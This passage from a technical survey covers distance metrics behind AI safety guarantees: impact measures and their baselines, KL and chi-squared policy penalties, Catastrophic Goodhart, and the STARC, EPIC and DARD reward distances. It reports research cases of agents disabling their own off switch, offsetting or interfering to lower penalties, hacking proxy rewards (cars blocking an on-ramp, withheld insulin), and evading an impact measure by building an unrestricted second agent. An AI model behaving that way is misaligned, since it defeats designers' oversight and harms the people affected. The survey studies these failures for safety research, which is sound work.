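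Without isoperimetry, the factor d can disappear from the law. Among 60,000 such images, the probability is above 99% that every pair differs by at least 0.25 in at least one of the first 32 colour values. A function that reads only these 32 values can then fit every random label of 1 or −1 with an L_∞ Lipschitz constant of 2/0.25 = 8. Storing the values and labels takes about 2 million parameters, however large the images are, whereas nd is about 9 billion for images with 150,528 colour values. Bubeck and Sellke believe that some version of their law holds for L_∞, but it would have to use a property of the data that these random images lack.

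This matters for their comparison with experiments, which they call highly speculative. Using a guess at the effective dimension of MNIST, they predicted that a robust model needs between 1 and 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments by other researchers, robust accuracy rose sharply at about 200,000 parameters and kept improving up to about 3 million. But the prediction is for L_2, and those experiments measured robustness in L_∞. For ImageNet they predicted 10 to 100 billion parameters, more than the one to two billion in the LipNeXt networks.

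The trade-off can also vanish if smoothness is measured by something other than a Lipschitz constant. Bubeck and Sellke cite a result for the Barron norm, which measures smoothness in a way suited to two-layer networks. Such a network can have the best possible Barron norm and the smallest possible size at the same time.

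## Impact measures and penalties for departing from a reference policy

Designers can describe an AI agent's task more easily than they can list all the damage it should avoid. Suppose that a robot earns reward for getting from A to B quickly, and that a vase stands on the shortest path. If the reward doesn't depend on the vase, the robot will break it to save time. An impact measure gives the robot a general reason to avoid such side effects. At each step, the robot receives

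> reward − λ · d(current state, baseline state),

where the baseline is a state of the world used for comparison, d is a distance between states, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) contrasts breaking a vase to take a shorter path with breaking eggs, which is necessary to make an omelette. With a suitable penalty weight λ, the penalty for breaking the vase is larger than the small gain from the shorter path, while the penalty for breaking the eggs is smaller than the reward for the omelette. This protection is weaker than a certificate, because nothing proves that a change with a small penalty is harmless.

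### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, but using it penalizes the agent for changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a small simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. The person eating the sushi would change the world irreversibly, so the agent can lower its penalty by taking the dish off the belt. They call this interference.

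The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had never done anything. An agent penalized for departing from this baseline has no reason to stop a person from eating sushi, because the person would have eaten it anyway. But suppose the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase breaks in the baseline, so after collecting the reward, the agent can lower its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting.

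The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. Each action is penalized only once, so the agent has no later penalty to avoid by undoing its effects. But some effects are delayed, as when the agent puts a vase on the belt and it breaks two steps later. To account for these, Krakovna and colleagues simulate what would follow from both the actual state and the baseline state if the agent did nothing more, and compare the two futures.

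Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that offsetting can be useful. An agent that leaves the house to go shopping should close the door behind it, or the wind may knock over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not reduce that penalty.

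Doing nothing can also be dangerous: a driver who stops steering on a winding road will crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent driving the car would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in it, because the coffee would also spill in the baseline, where the agent does nothing and the car crashes.

### Three distances between states

Two of the distances that Krakovna and colleagues compare use reachability. The reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x is the highest average of γ^N that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y. If γ = 1, this is the probability of ever reaching y. If γ is slightly below 1, states that take longer to reach count for less. With s as the current state and s′ as the baseline, the three distances are

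> unreachability: 1 − R(s; s′)
>
> relative reachability: (1/|S|) · Σ_x max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)
>
> attainable utility: (1/|𝓡|) · Σ_r |V_r(s′) − V_r(s)|.

The second sum is over all states x in the set S. The third is over a set 𝓡 of auxiliary rewards, which describe goals other than the agent's task. V_r(s) is the most reward of type r that the agent could collect starting from s. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, explains that the hope behind attainable utility is that an agent that remains able to pursue many random goals may also remain able to pursue the correct one.

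Relative reachability and attainable utility share the form

> Σ_x w_x · f(V_x(s′) − V_x(s)),

which Krakovna and colleagues call a value-difference measure. It requires a list of things to value, a weight for each and a function f. Relative reachability values access to each state and counts only losses, while attainable utility counts gains as well.

The reachability distances are asymmetric, so they are not metrics. An agent can break a vase but cannot restore it, so the unreachability of the baseline state from the current state is 1 if the vase is broken now but intact in the baseline, and 0 if it is intact now but broken in the baseline.

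### Results in small simulated worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of distance and baseline in the sushi and conveyor-belt worlds and in a third world, Box, where the agent has to push a box out of its way. The shortest route pushes the box permanently into a corner, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. "Varies" means the result depended on γ or f.

| Distance | Baseline | Sushi | Vase on belt | Box |
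|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Starting state | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Unreachability | Inaction | Safe | Varies | Unsafe |
| Unreachability | Stepwise inaction | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Relative reachability | Starting state | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
| Relative reachability | Inaction | Safe | Varies | Safe |
| Relative reachability | Stepwise inaction | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Attainable utility | Starting state | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
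| Attainable utility | Inaction | Safe | Varies | Safe |
| Attainable utility | Stepwise inaction | Safe | Safe | Safe |

Unreachability fails in Box with every baseline. Even after the longer route, the agent can't restore the exact earlier state, because pushing the box back leaves the agent on the other side of it. Unreachability therefore gives both routes the maximum penalty. It would also give the same penalty for breaking one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability distinguishes the routes because the shorter one leaves the box in a corner, which makes many more states unreachable.

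Unreachability with the starting-state baseline passes the sushi test only because the penalty is constant in that test. The agent can't return to the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty has no effect on its behaviour.

The function f also mattered in another test, where the agent could disable its own off switch. With the inaction baseline, the versions of relative reachability and attainable utility that counted only losses let the agent disable the switch, while the versions that also counted gains prevented it. But counting gains can also discourage an agent from making improvements that people want.

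Krakovna and colleagues chose the best λ for each combination using a measure of true performance that the agent couldn't see. Their results therefore show that a suitable λ existed, but not that a designer could have found it without already knowing which behaviour was safe.

### How the description of the world changes the penalty

Relative reachability depends on how the designer divides the world into states. Suppose a robot can stand in five places and a vase is either intact or broken, which gives ten states. While the vase is intact, the robot can reach all ten. Breaking it makes the five states with an intact vase unreachable, so with γ = 1 the relative reachability distance is 5/10 = 0.5.

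Suppose the description also records which of ten arrangements the broken pieces lie in, and the robot can sweep them from any arrangement into any other. Each of the five broken-vase states becomes ten, so there are now 55 states in total. Breaking the vase still makes only five states unreachable, so the distance falls to 5/55, or 0.09, although the world is the same. If the description instead records which of ten ways the intact vase faces, and the robot can turn it, breaking the vase makes 50 of the 55 states unreachable and the distance is 0.91.

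These differences can change what the robot does. Suppose the path through the vase saves 2 units of reward and λ is 10. With ten states, the penalty is 5, so the robot goes around. When the description includes the arrangement of the pieces, the penalty is 0.9, so the robot breaks the vase.

Increasing λ would restore the penalty for this one action but can't correct how actions rank against each other. Suppose one action makes 5 of the original 10 states unreachable and another makes 2 different states unreachable, so their distances are 0.5 and 0.2. Splitting each of those 2 states into ten variants gives 28 states in total. The distances become 5/28 ≈ 0.18 and 20/28 ≈ 0.71, so the second action now has the larger penalty at every positive λ.

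Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight that reflects how much people value being able to reach it. Dividing a state's weight among its variants would solve the problem in these examples. But someone then has to supply the weights, and a general impact measure was supposed to save designers from specifying values in such detail.

### How auxiliary rewards change the penalty

The attainable utility distance depends in the same way on its auxiliary rewards. Suppose four of them give 1 for standing in particular places and a fifth gives 1 if the vase is intact. Breaking the vase lowers one of the five attainable values from 1 to 0, so the distance, which is the average change, is 0.2. It would be 0 without the vase reward and 20 if that reward were 100.

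How the rewards are combined also matters. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) describe attainable utility as a normalized L_1 distance between two lists of attainable values. Running down the robot's battery lowers all five values by 0.3, so the average change is 0.3, compared with 0.2 for breaking the vase. Under L_∞, which uses the largest change, breaking the vase counts for more, with 1 against 0.3. The ranking reverses, as it did for the one-pixel and averaging classifiers.

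Turner's dissertation shows that attainable utility becomes a true metric if the finite list of rewards is replaced by a suitable probability distribution D. The distance between two probability distributions over states, P and Q, is then

> the average over rewards r drawn from D of |E_P V_r − E_Q V_r|.

This is a metric if D is continuous and the rewards have values between 0 and 1. Symmetry and the triangle inequality follow from the absolute value. Continuity ensures that different distributions over states are never at distance zero, because some of the rewards in D distinguish them.

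A finite list of auxiliary rewards only estimates this metric. Turner's error bound implies that 185 random rewards are enough to come within 0.1 of the true distance with 95% confidence. This assumes that distances are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and that the agent can calculate attainable values exactly. A finite list can also assign zero distance to different states, as happens above when no reward depends on the vase.

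Every D that meets the conditions gives a metric, so the theorem doesn't determine which D to use. But Turner also proved that for every such D, if an agent can move between two states in a single step in either direction, the distance between those states is below 1. The upper limit for any two states is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 if γ = 0.99, so easily reversible moves always have a small penalty.

### Larger experiments in SafeLife

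*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test, in which an agent builds or removes patterns in a large grid of living and dead cells. The rules come from Conway's Game of Life, so a small disturbance can spread. According to the paper, impact measures needed more research before they could work in such large, changing environments.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward. During random exploration, a neural network learned to compress the agent's view into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The side-effect score was the Wasserstein distance between the green cells at the end of an episode and the green cells that would have been there without the agent. The task reward didn't depend on green cells.

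The table compares the agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

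A simpler penalty, roughly the L_1 distance from the starting state, also kept side effects low in the first three tasks, and lower than attainable utility did in two of them. But it earned less reward. In the fourth task, where the grid changes by itself, the agent with this penalty wandered and usually earned nothing. Turner and colleagues explain that in a static world, the L_1 distance from the start is strongly correlated with the side-effect score. The penalty's success therefore depended on how well it matched the environment and the score.

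The choice of auxiliary reward also mattered. With a random projection of the agent's view in place of the learned number, side effects fell by 48% in the fourth task but by little or nothing in the others. Using more auxiliary rewards had helped in small worlds but did not bring the expected improvement here. A large enough λ made the agent stop moving.

### Change and harm

A penalty on change treats harmless and harmful changes alike unless the distance reflects people's values. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the total mass of waste. It may choose a reaction that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. No value of the penalty weight λ solves this, because the system shuts the plant down when λ is high and still favours the toxic reaction when λ is lower.

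Naiff and Goel describe a more extreme case. An AI system might calculate that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that this will significantly change the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing all humans would displace a trivial amount of mass in comparison. The features used to measure impact have to be ones that people care about. Choosing larger-scale features than the positions of atoms does not help, because planets are large objects too.

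In a chaotic environment, almost any action eventually changes the weather. If the distance counts such differences, every action looks harmful and the agent does nothing. Lowering λ enough to let the agent act may also let it cause real damage. The usual way to tune λ is to start high and lower it until the agent does something useful, but Lindner and colleagues warn that the agent could then go straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour.

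An agent may also be able to evade a distance metric that depends on its own abilities. Naiff and Goel report that an agent limited in how much power it can gain could build a second agent without that limit. Attainable utility might not register this, because it measures what the first agent can achieve. A distance between features of the world would not have this gap, because it would be the same whoever caused the change.

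Little work from 2025 and 2026 develops new distances of this kind. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) reuses the stepwise inaction baseline, and *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions reachability penalties only as background. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) allows any scoring function in place of the attainable values and adjusts λ while the agent operates. This gives formal guarantees on the rate of violations, but the designer still has to choose the scoring function. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalizes the rate of harm compared with a reference action, such as a less invasive treatment instead of surgery. This addresses the difference between change and harm, but it requires a measure of which outcomes are worse.

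### Small changes per action and large changes in outcome

Instead of comparing states of the world, a penalty can compare the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, with a policy that people already trust. Developers of language models often do this in reinforcement learning from human feedback. They train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then train the language model to maximize

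> average predicted reward − β · KL(new policy‖original policy),

where β plays the role of λ. The reward model is most reliable on text like the original model's, so the penalty is supposed to keep the new model where the predictions are accurate.

The KL divergence here compares action probabilities, and small differences at each step can add up to a large difference in outcome. For example, a trusted policy might have a 0.1% chance of knocking over a vase at each step, while a new policy has a 1% chance.

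| Number of steps | Chance per step, trusted policy | Chance per step, new policy | KL per step | Vase broken by the end, trusted policy | Vase broken by the end, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.014 | 10% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.00014 | 10% | 63% |

The outcomes are the same in both rows, but the KL divergence per step is 100 times smaller in the second. The total divergence until the vase breaks is about 0.9 in both. The change would therefore count against a limit on the total, but a limit on the average per action would permit it if the task is long enough.

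*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reports this effect in a simulation of diabetes treatment where the reward overemphasized the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the trusted policy in its actions but moved the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

They also proved that replacing KL with another f-divergence between actions does not solve the problem. For any such divergence, averaged over time, and any penalty that increases with it, there is an environment where some policy does better than the trusted policy on the penalized objective but worse on the true reward. The proof uses an irreversible step, like breaking the vase. The worse policy takes this step twice as often as the trusted one, but both take it so rarely that the penalty is tiny.

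The distinction disappears for a chatbot that receives one prompt and writes one response. The prompt doesn't depend on the policy, so comparing responses is the same as comparing everything that happens. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the two KL divergences also agree when each token counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. They expect this equivalence to fail for language models that use tools or hold long conversations, because the outside world affects what happens next.

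### A guarantee based on visited states

Laidlaw and colleagues propose comparing how often the two policies visit each combination of state and action. They measure the difference with the chi-squared divergence, χ², which is another name for the Pearson divergence. In their setting, the agent maximizes a proxy reward because nobody can write down the true one. The proxy has a correlation r with the true reward on the states and actions that the trusted policy visits. Their theorem states that

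> true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))/r,

where each gain is the improvement over the trusted policy, in standard deviations of that reward under the trusted policy.

The proof starts by rescaling both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the trusted policy. The proxy minus r times the true reward then has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The proxy's average can therefore exceed r times the true reward's average by at most √((1 − r²)χ²), and rearranging gives the theorem.

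For example, let r = 0.8 and χ² = 0.25. The penalty term is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so a proxy gain of 0.4 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. If χ² were 1, the same proxy gain would not guarantee any true gain, because the true reward could fall by up to 0.25.

Unlike relative reachability, this divergence doesn't change if someone splits a state into ten variants that both policies visit in the same proportions. It depends only on the ratio between the two policies' visits, and that ratio is the same for each variant as for the original state. But the divergence doesn't measure how much a state matters, so it penalizes visiting a harmless state that the trusted policy rarely visits as much as visiting an equally rare disastrous one.

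The theorem also doesn't cover a policy that does anything the trusted policy never does, and its bound uses a correlation with a true reward that nobody can observe directly. In some environments the bound never rises above zero, even though a better policy exists. The theorem guarantees an improvement only over the trusted policy, which may be poor. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes a baseline for measuring change from a baseline for judging performance, and the trusted policy serves as both here.

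### Experiments with four penalties

Laidlaw and colleagues tested these penalties in five environments where maximizing the proxy leads to bad behaviour. In the traffic simulation, for example, the proxy was average speed, and self-driving cars raised it by blocking a motorway on-ramp so that cars already on the motorway could move freely. The table gives the true reward (higher is better), in thousands for traffic and glucose.

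| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Tomato watering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL between actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² between actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL between visited states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | not separate | 6.86 |
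| χ² between visited states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | not separate | 9.17 |

Penalizing differences in visited states and actions, rather than in actions alone, made the largest difference for glucose, where both action-only penalties did slightly worse than the trusted policy. The choice between KL and χ² usually mattered less. Including actions along with visited states was also important. In the traffic simulation, a χ² penalty on visited states alone gave −2.18, hardly better than the trusted policy.

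Each figure is the median of five runs at the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. As in the experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, a designer who couldn't observe the true reward might choose a worse setting. The divergence between visited states is hard to calculate, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate it. The theorem applies only to the exact divergence.

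### When a tiny KL divergence allows a huge reward

Even a KL penalty on the whole outcome can fail if the reward model sometimes makes very large errors. A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential function. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, for any such reward, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original policy. If the extreme values come from errors, that policy may be no more useful than the original.

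The policy achieves this by very occasionally producing an extremely overrated response. Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³ under the original policy. The table shows two policies that produce such errors more often and otherwise behave like the original.

| Size of error, at least | Chance under original policy | Chance under new policy | Resulting average reward, at least | KL | χ² |
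|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 1% | 100 | 0.22 | 10⁸ |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.01% | 100 | 0.003 | 10¹⁰ |

In the second row, the KL divergence is much smaller but the contribution to the average reward is the same. KL grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the response's new and original probabilities, while χ² grows with the ratio itself. The errors have finite variance under the original policy, so a small χ² rules out both policies by the Cauchy–Schwarz step in the previous proof. With even heavier tails, the variance can be infinite, and the bound then gives no protection.

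A KL penalty works better if large errors in the reward are rare enough. Kwa and colleagues proved that for light-tailed rewards, a small KL divergence allows only a small change in average reward. If the errors are also independent of true usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty can make the model arbitrarily useful. They add that real errors probably aren't independent.

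They looked for heavy tails in two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 responses from a language model looked approximately normal, which suggests light tails. Scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret in the larger model. They also searched directly for strings with high scores. Using the best one in 1% of responses would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35, so it was a poor way to exploit the reward. These tests cover only two models from 2024 or earlier, and later reward models could have heavier tails.

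Training might also fail to find the policies in the theorem, since they are only one of many families with a high reward. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward would prevent the failure the theorem describes. The designer can therefore keep KL as the distance between policies and bound the reward instead.

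## How a choice of metric can be justified

A distance used in a safety guarantee has a purpose, and that purpose can rule out many of the candidates. Anyone who defends a distance can give this reply to the objection that similarity is never objective, while accepting that the objection is true of similarity in general, because any two things are alike in some ways and different in others.

### The ugly duckling theorem

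In 1969 Satosi Watanabe proved that if every possible property counts equally, any two different things are as similar as any other two. The result is called the ugly duckling theorem because it implies that a duckling resembles a swan as much as two swans resemble each other.

Take three images: a photograph of a cat, a slightly brighter copy of it, and a photograph of a truck. If we define a property as the set of images that have it, there are 2³ = 8 possible properties. Two images agree on a property if both have it or both lack it.

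| Images with the property | Do the cat and its copy agree? | Do the cat and the truck agree? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| Cat | No | No |
| Copy | No | Yes |
| Truck | Yes | No |
| Cat and copy | Yes | No |
| Cat and truck | No | Yes |
| Copy and truck | No | No |
| All three | Yes | Yes |

Each pair agrees on four of the eight properties. "Shows an animal" is true of the cat and its copy, "has its original brightness" is true of the cat and the truck, and there is no logical reason to count one property and ignore the other. With n things there are 2^n properties, and any two things agree on exactly half of them.

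The number of disagreements is a metric, but it puts every pair of images at distance 4. A ball with a radius below 4 contains only the original image, and a ball of radius 4 contains all three. To get a useful distance, someone has to give some properties more weight than others. If "shows an animal" has weight 1 and everything else has weight 0, the cat is at distance 0 from its copy and 1 from the truck.

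Counting only simple properties doesn't avoid the choice, because which properties are simple depends on the language. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this with the word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. In a language where "grue" is a basic word, "green" needs the complicated definition. Watanabe (1986) proved a general theorem in *Epistemological Relativity* that covers both grue and the ugly duckling.

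### Naming the respect

Goodman argued in 1972 that a claim of similarity is empty until someone says in what respect the two things are similar. In his example, three people at an airport would group the same luggage differently, because a spectator may notice shape and colour, the pilot cares about weight, and a passenger cares about owner and destination.

In *Respects for Similarity* (1993), Medin, Goldstone and Gentner took the criticism seriously and reviewed the psychological evidence. In one experiment, people judged a raccoon and a snake to be much more similar when the context was pets than when no context was given. In another, the instructions affected whether L_1 or L_2 distance better described people's judgements, so human perception doesn't determine a single exponent.

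But Medin and colleagues also argued that these changes are systematic. Once the context fixes the respect in which things are compared, much of the freedom to choose a metric disappears. For the pilot, who compares bags by weight, two bags of equal weight are at distance zero whatever their colour, and a 20 kg bag is closer to a 21 kg bag than to a 30 kg one.

This still leaves some choice of metric. The pilot could use the difference in kilograms or its square root. Both rank pairs of bags identically, but switching from one to the other can break a Lipschitz bound. If volume matters as well as weight, someone also has to decide how many litres count as much as a kilogram. A good justification therefore needs a purpose precise enough to settle the scale and how much each quantity counts.

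### Deriving a distance from regret

The most fully developed case concerns reward functions. Developers who train an agent on a reward learned from data want to know how far that reward is from the true one. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, explain why L_2 distance is a poor measure of this. Multiplying a reward by a million does not change how it ranks policies, but the result is far from the original in L_2 distance. A tiny reward and its negative are close in L_2 distance but rank all policies in opposite orders.

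They started instead from regret, the true reward lost by relying on the learned one. Let J₁(π) be the expected total reward of policy π under the true reward R₁, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, and let J₂(π) be the same for the learned reward R₂. A distance d is *sound* if there is a constant U such that

> J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

for every pair of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁). The left-hand side is the true loss from switching to a policy that looks at least as good under the learned reward. The bracket is the gap between the best and worst policies, so the bound is on the share of the available reward that the switch can lose.

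A sound distance could still be large when the worst-case regret is low. A distance is *complete* if there is a positive constant L such that some switch of this kind loses at least L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂). The definition also requires the distance between two rewards to be zero if, under each of them, all policies have equal value. If d is sound and complete, a small distance is both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret.

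### How STARC compares two rewards

STARC stands for Standardised Reward Comparison. It is a family of pseudometrics, all with the same three steps.

1. **Canonicalise.** Two kinds of change to a reward leave the ranking of policies alone. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. The additions cancel along the way, except for a term that depends only on the starting state. Redistribution changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but not their average, for example by replacing an even chance of 0 or 2 with a certain 1. The first step replaces all rewards that differ only in these ways by a single representative.
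2. **Normalise.** Divide the result by its size under some norm, so that multiplying a reward by a positive constant makes no difference.
3. **Measure.** Take the distance between the two results, using any metric that is bilipschitz equivalent to a norm.

One formula for the first step is

> c(R)(s, a, s′) = the average over S′ of R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′),

where S′ is the random next state after action a, and V(s) is the expected total reward from s under some fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random.

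Suppose a delivery robot chooses one of three roads every morning, and its choice doesn't affect the next day. The true rewards are 2 for a back road, 1 for the main road and 0 for the road past a school. There is only one state, so V is the average reward m divided by 1 − γ, and −V + γV equals −m. This means the first step just subtracts the average, which turns (2, 1, 0) into (1, 0, −1). Dividing by the L_2 length gives (0.71, 0, −0.71). The table compares four learned rewards with the true one, using half the L_2 distance in the last step to keep the result between 0 and 1.

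| Learned reward | Plain L_2 distance | After step 1 | STARC distance | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 40, 30) | 68.7 | (10, 0, −10) | 0 | 0% |
| (2, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 | (1.17, −0.33, −0.83) | 0.14 | 25% |
| (2, 0, 1) | 1.4 | (1, −1, 0) | 0.5 | 75% |
| (0, 1, 2) | 2.8 | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 | 100% |

The plain L_2 distance is largest for the first reward, which is harmless, while the STARC distance rises with the regret. The 75% in the third row comes from a tie between two policies. Under (2, 0, 1), always driving past the school earns 1 a day, and so does splitting the days evenly between the other two roads. Under the true reward, the first policy earns 0 and the second earns 1.5. That difference is 75% of the gap between the best and worst policies, which is 2.

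### Why the answer is unique up to a constant

Skalse and colleagues proved that every STARC metric is sound and complete, and that any other pseudometric with both properties is bilipschitz equivalent to them. The second result has a short proof. Let W be the worst-case regret as a share of the available reward. Leaving aside rewards that are indifferent between all policies, a sound and complete d satisfies L · d ≤ W ≤ U · d. If d′ satisfies the same condition with constants L′ and U′, then

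> d ≤ W/L ≤ (U′/L) · d′,

and the same argument with the roles exchanged bounds d′ by a multiple of d.

The uniqueness therefore comes from the definition of regret. All these distances follow the same quantity W, and a different definition of regret could lead to a different family.

### EPIC and DARD

Two earlier distances between rewards don't have both properties. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It removes potential shaping and then computes √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions. They proved that the regret from using the best policy for the wrong reward is at most

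> 16K · ‖R₁‖_2 · D_EPIC(R₁, R₂)/(1 − γ),

where K limits how much more often the best policies make any transition than the chosen distribution does.

This bound is relative to the size of the reward function, which can be very different from the amount of reward that policies can gain or lose. If two rewards give the same huge values to impossible transitions and small, opposite values to possible ones, their correlation can be close to 1 and their EPIC distance close to 0, even though they rank the policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues proved that EPIC is not sound in any environment. It is also not complete, because it can assign a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically.

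Gleave and colleagues included transitions that cannot occur during training because they may become possible after deployment. EPIC doesn't depend on how the environment works, so its bound can cover environments that nobody has tested. But no distance that ignores the environment can give a lower bound on regret in every environment. If the environment moves to a random state whatever the agent does, and rewards depend only on the state, every policy has the same expected return, so regret is zero whatever the distance. STARC has a lower bound because it takes the environment's transition probabilities into account.

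DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), which Wulfe and colleagues proposed in 2022, also uses the transition probabilities, but they did not prove a regret bound for it. Skalse and colleagues showed that DARD is not complete, using an example with three states that follow each other in a fixed cycle. In this example, two rewards are zero for every possible transition and differ only for impossible ones. All policies are equally good under both rewards, yet the DARD distance between the rewards is positive.

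### How well the distances predict regret

Skalse and colleagues also compared 223 pseudometrics on random environments with 32 states and four actions. They generated 49,152 pairs of rewards and measured how closely each pseudometric correlated with regret, this time counting only the regret of optimal policies.

| First step | Norms for steps 2 and 3 | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | L_2 | 0.778 |
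| DARD | L_2 | 0.782 |
| STARC | L_2 | 0.856 |
| STARC | L_1 | 0.873 |
| EPIC | L_∞ (weighted in step 2) | 0.052 |

STARC's first step did better than EPIC's in 40 of the 42 combinations of norms. In the last row, which uses the same first step as EPIC, changing the norms removed almost all of the correlation. The choice of norms mattered less for STARC, but bilipschitz equivalent distances can still differ in how well they predict, because they can rank pairs of rewards differently.

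For a simulated robot arm with continuous movements, the distances had to be estimated from samples. A reward equivalent to the true one had an estimated distance of 0.90 from it, although the correct value is 0. The negative of the true reward had an estimated distance of 1.71. The estimates put the rewards in the expected order, so they could help someone choose between learned rewards. But a regret bound depends on the distance itself, and an error of 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2 is too large for a regret bound.

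### Limits of the regret argument

The constants in these bounds can be very large. For environments of the size used in the experiment, Gleave and colleagues guarantee only that K is at most 32² × 4 = 4,096 if the chosen distribution is uniform. With γ = 0.95, the factor 16K/(1 − γ) in their bound can then reach 1.3 million. The proof for STARC also contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ), and it uses constants for converting between norms, which are not always as small as they could be.

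An example with rare emergencies shows that this is not only a weakness of the proofs. Suppose a robot faces one decision on ordinary days and a different one in emergencies, which occur at random on one day in a million. The true reward is 1 for the right choice in an emergency and 0 otherwise. The learned reward is the same, except that it adds 0.01 for one of the two options on ordinary days. The STARC distance, computed as in the table of delivery routes, is only 0.005. But a policy that collects the 0.01 every ordinary day and always chooses wrongly in emergencies earns more learned reward than a policy that never collects it and always chooses correctly in emergencies. Switching from the second policy to the first loses all of the true reward.

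The best policy under the learned reward would still make the right choice in emergencies, so the loss in this example occurs only if training stops at an imperfect policy. Whether that loss should count depends on how regret is defined. Counting every apparent improvement is cautious. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) call their definition of regret "quite strong" and suggest that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances.

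The guarantee is also limited to one environment and one value of γ. Skalse and Abate studied methods that infer a person's reward from their behaviour. If such a method assumes the wrong transition probabilities or the wrong γ, however small the error, it cannot guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5 between the inferred and the true reward. This holds for all three standard models of how behaviour depends on reward. In the delivery example, a distance of 0.5 allowed a regret of 75%.

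A STARC distance can be computed from samples of what happens after each action, without a formula for the environment. It also requires an estimate of V, which takes much more computation than the sample-based versions of EPIC and DARD, according to *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025). Because a true reward is also needed for comparison, the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends these distances for evaluation on datasets that include the true rewards. Outside such tests, Gleave and colleagues suggest using distances to group rewards learned by different methods, since a reward that several methods learn is more likely to be right.

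### Requiring invariance

A designer who can't describe the decision in such detail may still know which changes ought to make no difference. The first two steps of STARC are requirements of this kind. For probability distributions, the best-known result is a theorem that Nikolai Čencov proved in 1972. It concerns the lengths of very small changes and requires that they stay the same when someone renames the outcomes or splits an outcome into variants in fixed proportions. Up to a constant factor, only one smooth way of measuring length (a Riemannian metric) meets this requirement. It is the Fisher information metric, which gives a small change dp in the probabilities p a squared length of

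> Σ (dp_i)²/p_i.

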